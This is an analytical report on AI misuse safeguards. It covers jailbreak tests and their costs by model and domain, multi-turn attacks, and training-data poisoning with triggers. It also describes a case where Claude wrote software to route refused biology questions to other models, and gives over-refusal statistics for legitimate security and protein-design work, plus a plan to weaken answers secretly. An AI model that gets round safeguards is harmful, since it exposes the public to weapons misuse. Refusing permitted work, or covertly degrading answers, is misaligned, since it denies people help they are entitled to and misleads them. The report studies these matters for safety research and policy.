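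Biology was the only domain where all four models held. Filters in front of the model may explain part of this. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and none in those two domains. Claude's service blocked every request in all five domains. But GPT held in chemistry even though its service blocked almost no chemical requests before the model could answer, so other defences can work too. A partial filter isn't enough, since Grok's service blocked 39% of chemical requests and chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break.

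SpaceXAI's safeguards improved in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, but not in the other four domains. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

The scoring may overstate how well safeguards held in biology. AI graders judged whether each answer was harmful. When Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders seldom reported a false success but missed 24% of real ones overall and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. They did record those ten on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be perfectly even. Still, a finding of no universal jailbreaks is less certain in biology than in cyber, where the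 graders missed 11% of successes. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not change the ranking of the models.

Under their proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which follows from the test, a model passes if no known or easily discoverable version of these jailbreaks can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The bar is deliberately low, requiring only defences that other developers have publicly described and already use, such as separate filters on questions and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not make a model secure but that failing shows it is behind the state of the art. In the July test, Gemini and Grok failed, while Claude and GPT did not. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

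The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and tries again. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they are expensive, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. A model can therefore meet the standard and still be breakable. In June 2026, a month before the test, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, reportedly after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic complied by suspending the model for all customers.

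### Why different tests give different success rates

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) concluded that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. This figure comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to hijack a model with specially written input, rather than requests for help with weapons, so it is a reasonable guide to how easily someone could subvert an AI agent but a poor one to how easily someone could get help with a toxin. The update also reports that the success rates developers publish for these attacks have been falling slightly, and that there is little real-world evidence on how well safeguards work.

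Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. Their main example is that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to make it misbehave in response to a trigger. That is a different problem from a user asking for dangerous help, so this finding and AISI's 40-fold improvement can both be true.

The security company Gray Swan tests AI models' weapons safeguards, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks them. The estimates are 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological misuse on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Neon's chemical safeguards and 13% of the time against Astra's.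 iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that the tracker also found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the real chances may be higher for both models.

Tests with a single message can badly understate the risk from a long conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models both ways. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with a single message and 8% to 88% over several turns. The rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, although Amazon's three Nova models were harder to break in longer conversations. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks over several turns by 45 percentage points. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may not realise that it is also weakening a safeguard.

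*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers also got past the biology safeguards of the major chatbots within five turns. This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that all four models held in biology, because the two groups measured different things. Cisco showed that a persistent user can get some dangerous answers, while FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which matter more to a novice working through a whole weapons project. Cisco's result is more relevant to an expert who lacks only one piece of information and might need just one answer.

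### When nobody switches the safeguard on

All these tests assume that the safeguards are running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any of the traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

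The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off two safeguards, blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached reviewers.

Vetting was weak too. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and the risk report acknowledges that many vendors could not have stopped even the lower category of weapons-seeker that Anthropic plans for, and that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

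Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. This is reassuring about what happened, though a single AI model did the reading and could have missed a well-disguised request. It doesn't show that the safeguard can block harmful requests, because the review came too late to stop any answer.

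Public testing could not have found this gap, because organisations such as FAR.AI use the models through the same service as paying customers, where the classifiers were on. In January 2026, in the middle of the eleven months, Anthropic's researchers published results for the improved classifiers described above, but those results do not cover the traffic that bypassed the filters.

### Anthropic holds back its new models

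Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei announced this on November 30, 2026, along with a six-week delay to the training of the company's next model. He said that no security or safety problem had prompted the training delay. Anthropic is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring.

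The decision fits the middle-ground position closely, since Anthropic is still building models but limiting who can use them. It also shows how a developer with some of the strongest measured safeguards rates them. The same 1% failure rate does more damage on a more capable model, so filters that were adequate for Fable 5 may not be for its successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the decision came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

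A model held back from release stays on the company's own systems, where staff and contractors may still use it. The contractor gap arose in this internal access. Amodei has asked for laws that would extend risk assessments to models that developers use only internally. The decision to hold the model back also doesn't bind competitors, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon twelve days earlier.

### Does a higher cost stop attackers?

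The argument for layered safeguards is that they make misuse hard enough to deter most people. Claude and GPT withstood 1,500 jailbreaks that included hundreds of effective ones, and Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, so it is not a complete outsider, but its ranking reflects badly on some large companies.

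Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats, takes the opposing view that no model can be fully protected from a sufficiently persistent user, Digital Trends reported in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but a state or an organised group can assign one person to it for a day. Such a group can also switch to another chatbot. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a study that found terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them when necessary.

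Attackers who can choose freely among providers face only the lowest cost in each column of FAR.AI's table. For chemical weapons, that is Grok's $102. If SpaceXAI alone raised its safeguards to Claude's level, the lowest cost would rise only to Gemini's $307. If Google also did so, it would rise above $14,200. A single company's excellent filters therefore do little for public safety until the last weak provider improves. In biology, the lowest cost across all four companies was already above $14,200, so the argument for layered safeguards is much stronger there. This calculation leaves out open-weight models, which Davies found about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

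On present evidence, good safeguards probably stop many unskilled people, more reliably in biology than in other areas. No one has shown that they stop a capable group, and in July 2026 such a group could have used a weaker model instead for chemistry, explosives or cyber.

To help settle how much the added cost matters, testers should measure the cost of an adaptive attack while the developer's account monitoring is running. FAR.AI's calculation assumes that an attacker sends about 100 dangerous requests to confirm that a single jailbreak is reliable. A developer that closed accounts after 20 such requests would make this far harder, but a dollar figure based on the price of computing wouldn't include that difficulty. Testers should also report results separately for novices and experts, because the two camps have different attackers in mind.

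It is also unclear what people do after a refusal. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the hundreds of users who reportedly asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, but some had already received step-by-step answers. By comparing such cases, companies could see how many of these people gave up and how many turned up on another service. A high rate of switching would support Chang's side of the argument, and a low one would mean that even uneven safeguards prevent a good deal of harm.

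The speed of repair also matters, because a jailbreak that works for a day is much less useful to a weapons project than one that works for six months. AISI shares the vulnerabilities it finds with developers, who fix them. Its biology tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens. But Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that developers dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act. Published repair times would show whether he is right.

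Finally, developers could publish the share of all traffic, including traffic from staff and contractors, on which each safeguard actually ran. This is the simplest of these measurements, and it would have exposed Anthropic's gap in May 2025. Real events will be a harsher test, and *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the Harvard study that Casper helped write, contains nine falsifiable predictions that can be compared with what happens.

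## What do safeguards cost people with legitimate purposes?

A developer can make a filter harder to evade by having it block more, but it then also withholds more answers from lawful users. How many it withholds depends largely on how rare harmful requests are.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests are harmful.

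In general, suppose a share h of all requests is harmful, and the filter flags a share c of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. The harmful share of everything it flags is then

h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f).

In the example, h is 0.00001, c is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.94%. Raising c to 1 would increase the result only to 0.99%. When harm is this rare, the result depends much more on f than on c.

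The developer decides how suspicious a request must look before the filter flags it. Lowering this threshold flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The table shows three hypothetical settings for the same 10 million requests.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Middle | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
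| Strict | 99 | 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Moving a safeguard from a loose to a middle setting produces 360 extra false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, and moving from middle to strict produces 22,500. A developer worried about an engineered epidemic might accept that many false alarms, but one worried about stolen passwords probably wouldn't.

The middle setting is close to what developers use. Cunningham and colleagues set one version of Anthropic's weapons filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The company's 2025 filters had refused 0.38% of real traffic, a rate that limited their practical use. The January 2026 system reduced it to 0.05%.

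Judging accounts instead of single requests can remove many false alarms. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and ten attackers send all 100 harmful ones. If the developer acts only on accounts with at least three flags, and false alarms fall at random, it will catch practically every attacker and probably no innocent user.

But false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. Suppose instead that all 10,000 fall on 2,000 biologists, because the filter flags half of their questions. About 1,900 of them would reach three flags, and only 1 in 190 of the accounts the developer acted on would belong to an attacker. The remaining errors would all affect people whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to catch.

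To tell those people from attackers, a developer needs evidence beyond the subject of their questions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic could not establish what the researchers intended, but it closed the accounts because they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide their location and purpose. Concealment is better evidence than subject matter, but a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might also hide their location to get access.

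### The launch of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose a strict setting for the filters that pass flagged questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the new ones sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic made this change because it was worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

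In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained how it set its cybersecurity filters. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find flaws in software, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches harmful requests that look only slightly suspicious. It also means that someone who finds a minor jailbreak usually gets answers only to requests in the margin.

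Anthropic's figure is fewer than 5% of sessions. At 5%, someone who opened three sessions every working day would be switched to the weaker model about three times a month. But this is an average across users, and a novelist might never trigger the filters while a biologist might trigger them constantly. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

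The angriest complaints were about Anthropic's plan to weaken answers about building frontier models in ways users could not see. The system card, a 319-page safety disclosure, listed the possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

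AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible filters as consistent, but wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the hidden restriction misled users and that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction, so that the company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI work but everyone else could, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

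Hidden weakening also causes problems that visible filters don't. Researchers whom the system flags by mistake can't complain about an error they don't know about, and they may publish results that the weakened answers have distorted.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy on June 10 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but software developers who connect to the model directly would now get a reason for each refusal. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

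A government order took Fable 5 offline on June 12. The model came back on July 1 with an additional cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had built to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. The filter stopped that technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the company's own tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. The filter therefore gave programmers more false alarms while blocking a technique that added little marginal risk.

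The biology filter was as broad as before. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected users' screenshots from the first days of July, which showed the filters flagging questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted one in which the service would not list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. These screenshots don't measure how often the filters make such mistakes.

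### What security staff and biologists lose

David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, calls the burden that safeguards place on security teams a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to unpack malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, which asked its usual cloud model to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. The model refused, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch because hosting such models is its business. Cisco sells security services, so it benefits if customers conclude that they can't rely on a chatbot company in an emergency. Still, Bianco's advice to record how often the model refuses and keep a substitute ready is easy to follow.

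*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defensive cybersecurity requests. The 2,390 requests came from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all had a legitimate purpose. Models refused 12.2% of them. Refusals were most common where defenders most needed help, reaching 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening a system against attack.

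Stating a legitimate purpose made models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Attackers make the same claims, so models may have learned to treat them as a warning sign.

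Campbell and colleagues also tested what triggers refusals. A predictor based only on whether a request contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One based on a numerical representation of the request's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful material, so defenders couldn't reliably avoid refusals by leaving out a few words.

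These rates are probably a poor guide to current models. Campbell and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals.

In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions that differed only in the target: a human protein (harmless), a protein from a dangerous germ (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). Each model received each request five times. The study also included 15 requests that openly sought to make something more harmful, which any model should refuse. The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

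| Model | Harmless target | Dual-use target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse openly harmful requests without blocking a third or more of ordinary protein design. Refusing a dual-use request can also be wrong, because those requests still had a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote.

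Weidener and colleagues used no jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether broader filters are harder to bypass. FAR.AI's July test used jailbreaks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology safeguards withstood them. That suggests broad refusal isn't the only way to prevent misuse in biology, although FAR.AI's graders missed a third of successful attacks in that field.

A refusal does more damage in automated research, where a language model runs a chain of specialised programs, because one refusal can stop the whole chain. Filters can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, respectively. A laboratory using either model for screening would get no verdict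 on most of the toxin-like sequences.

These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of traffic. Few people design proteins, so a filter can refuse most of their requests without noticeably raising the average refusal rate. Developers who publish only the average leave out the effect on the professions that are refused most often.

### Thirty days of records

Judging accounts over time requires keeping records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing every prompt and answer for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised by contract that it would store nothing. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because the company already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, hoping one works, and a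 spying campaign may look harmless one message at a time.

Anthropic says it doesn't train models on these records. By default, its staff can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

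These exceptions matter because many flagged conversations could be false alarms. If the proportion were the same as in the invented example, 99 out of 100 flagged conversations would belong to innocent people, and staff could read those conversations and the company could keep them for longer.

Business customers also worried about governments. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, written for corporate buyers, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, Anthropic said the policy had nothing to do with a recent White House order on sharing models with the government before release. Whatever the motive for the policy, a company can receive a legal demand for any records it holds.

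### Did Anthropic narrow its filters?

At the launch, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to send fewer harmless requests to the weaker model over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic argued that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filters, which would have kept the model from everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology.

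The company's record before Fable 5 gave users some reason for doubt. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless protein-design requests more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them.

On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had narrowed its biology classifier by rewriting the rules with advice from experts, describing permitted uses in more detail and retraining the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly go through.

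On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said its cybersecurity filters would interrupt people using its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this drop to letting the model search for software flaws, which the filters had blocked. So the improvement comes partly from a more permissive rule, not only a more accurate filter. External testers found no critical jailbreak, but the company's tests can't show how much additional misuse the new rule allows.

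Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interruptions from its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic also changed its data policy. Under a new system, business customers will keep the records in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic has therefore temporarily given up the records it said in June it needed to detect attacks spread over many requests.

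The remaining filters still seem to reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version for vetted users, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap could be chance, but Anthropic itself says its filters probably lower Fable's scores.

Professionals have gained less than the general public. When users ask Fable 5.1 to write working attacks, test a system by breaking into it, or help with research and development in the life sciences, it still passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's alternative for these users is vetted access to Mythos 5.1, but in September it offered that model only to a set of American organisations.

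## Do safeguards reduce the risk of biological and chemical attacks?

The biology and chemistry filters on Claude Fable 5 interrupt a good deal of legitimate science, so it matters how many attacks they prevent. That depends on how much risk the model would add without the filters and how much of that risk they remove.

Test scores suggest that models could help attackers a lot. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the nonprofit SecureBio to measure whether someone can work out why an experiment failed. But Anthropic has argued that a written test isn't enough to judge biological risk, and that evaluations should involve real people in conditions close to an actual threat.

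### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, run for the nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

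The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Success meant completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The trial could have detected only a large advantage, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference.

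The AI group did make more partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate by about two successes per 100 novices. Since the classifiers were off, safeguards could have prevented at most roughly those two.

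The laboratory supplied everything the participants needed. They didn't have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or turn a virus into a weapon, so the trial measured how quickly novices learn some of the skills an attacker would need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design.

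### What the 2025 result shows about current models

The best models in the trial were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. How far the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed.

One reason was that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Homeland Security News Wire reported that SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later read the participants' conversations and also found frequent errors. The participants' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and more accurate models would remove some of the difficulty.

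Novices also struggled to get the best out of the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices biology problems on a computer rather than in a laboratory and compared working with AI to working with the internet alone. One group of 10 participants came from fields such as philosophy, and another of 47 had scientific training and programming experience. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, the Hindustan Times reported, while leading experts averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own. Practice and better software might close some of the gap between the novices and the models they used.

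The last obstacle was the manual work, which is probably the slowest to change. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about late-2026 models. Anthropic similarly states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

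Forecasters expect the success rate of people using AI in the lab to rise modestly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict Active Site's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the real figures, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have relied too heavily on the result they had just seen. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI's test scores would rise.

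### How much risk forecasters think safeguards remove

No trial can measure how often AI's help will lead to epidemics, so researchers have asked for estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans are to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table gives the median expert's answer under different assumptions.

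| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The baseline is the experts' forecast with no particular assumption about AI's abilities, so it already includes any help they expected AI to be giving by 2028.

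In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline and the two protective measures remove 0.85, or about 90%. That figure is rough, because subtracting one median from another does not give the typical expert's view of the difference. It also depends on demanding conditions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines "safeguards" as a requirement that frontier models be closed-weight, together with measures against jailbreaks. Screening meant that major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check both their customers and their orders. Neither condition holds today. The 0.4% also combines the two measures, so it doesn't show which matters more.

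AI had already met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. SecureBio and the institute found that o3 matched a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025, although most participants had not expected that until after 2030. Experts who held to their own conditional forecasts should therefore have raised their estimates about fivefold. But the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its question covered a slightly broader event, an outbreak causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the laboratory results, the median fell to 0.2%. The two panels had different members, but the comparison suggests that experts rely less on test scores when making an actual estimate than when answering a hypothetical question.

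They also disagree enormously. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a lower estimate than the institute's, but one that rises by a similar proportion. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how certain test results would change the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also made a significant difference in a study of attack planning, the annual risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Active Site's trial gives some idea of how far 2025 models were from that 10-point increase. Even at the top of the statistical range for the trial's three core tasks, which were easier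 than making influenza, AI would have added about nine percentage points.

### Five biology cases from Anthropic's records

Forecasts and trials mostly concern novices, but the researchers in the biology part of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, including those behind the chikungunya proposal, were professional scientists. The company does not claim that any of them meant harm, and their work could have contributed to either medicine or a weapon.

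| Research | What Anthropic's classifiers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying the chikungunya virus | Blocked the initial requests | The users' platform sent refused questions to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu viruses to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Claude helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Allowed it | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
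| A library of animal venoms | Mostly allowed it | Anthropic closed the account for evading regional restrictions |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly allowed it | The researcher had Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in official reports |

The bird flu case is the best evidence that classifiers can reduce an attacker's gains. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgment fits what is known about how weak those two models are at expert biology.

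The chikungunya case shows how protection can fail even when the classifier works. An outside platform served dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The classifier stopped the grant proposal and prompted an investigation, and in May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks the platform had software that sent biology questions straight to more permissive models. Claude had written much of that software because the developer described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit the written results.

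In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as designed. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, not to detect professionals working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research while blocking the harm, because it cannot reliably tell what a specialist intends. The company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users, with records kept to detect misuse. Scientists had complained about refusals, and this approach burdens them with identity checks instead.

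Anthropic picked the five cases for being notable, so they can't show how often its filters succeed. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Filters on models, or controls on materials?

People who put most weight on model safeguards worry that AI could give would-be attackers the skills they lack. Amodei has warned that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", in an essay quoted by Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Very few people want to cause mass death, and those who do rarely have the training, so the number of capable attackers could grow quickly if AI supplied it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that getting an organised answer to a typed question is very different from searching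 for the pieces and probably failing. On this view, a filter on the model is a cheap way to intervene before anyone has bought equipment.

The opposing side thinks getting the knowledge was never the hard part. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that an attacker must succeed at a chain of mostly physical steps, such as obtaining materials, growing an organism, keeping it stable and releasing it. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is less than 1%, so the odds stay very low even with help on a few steps.

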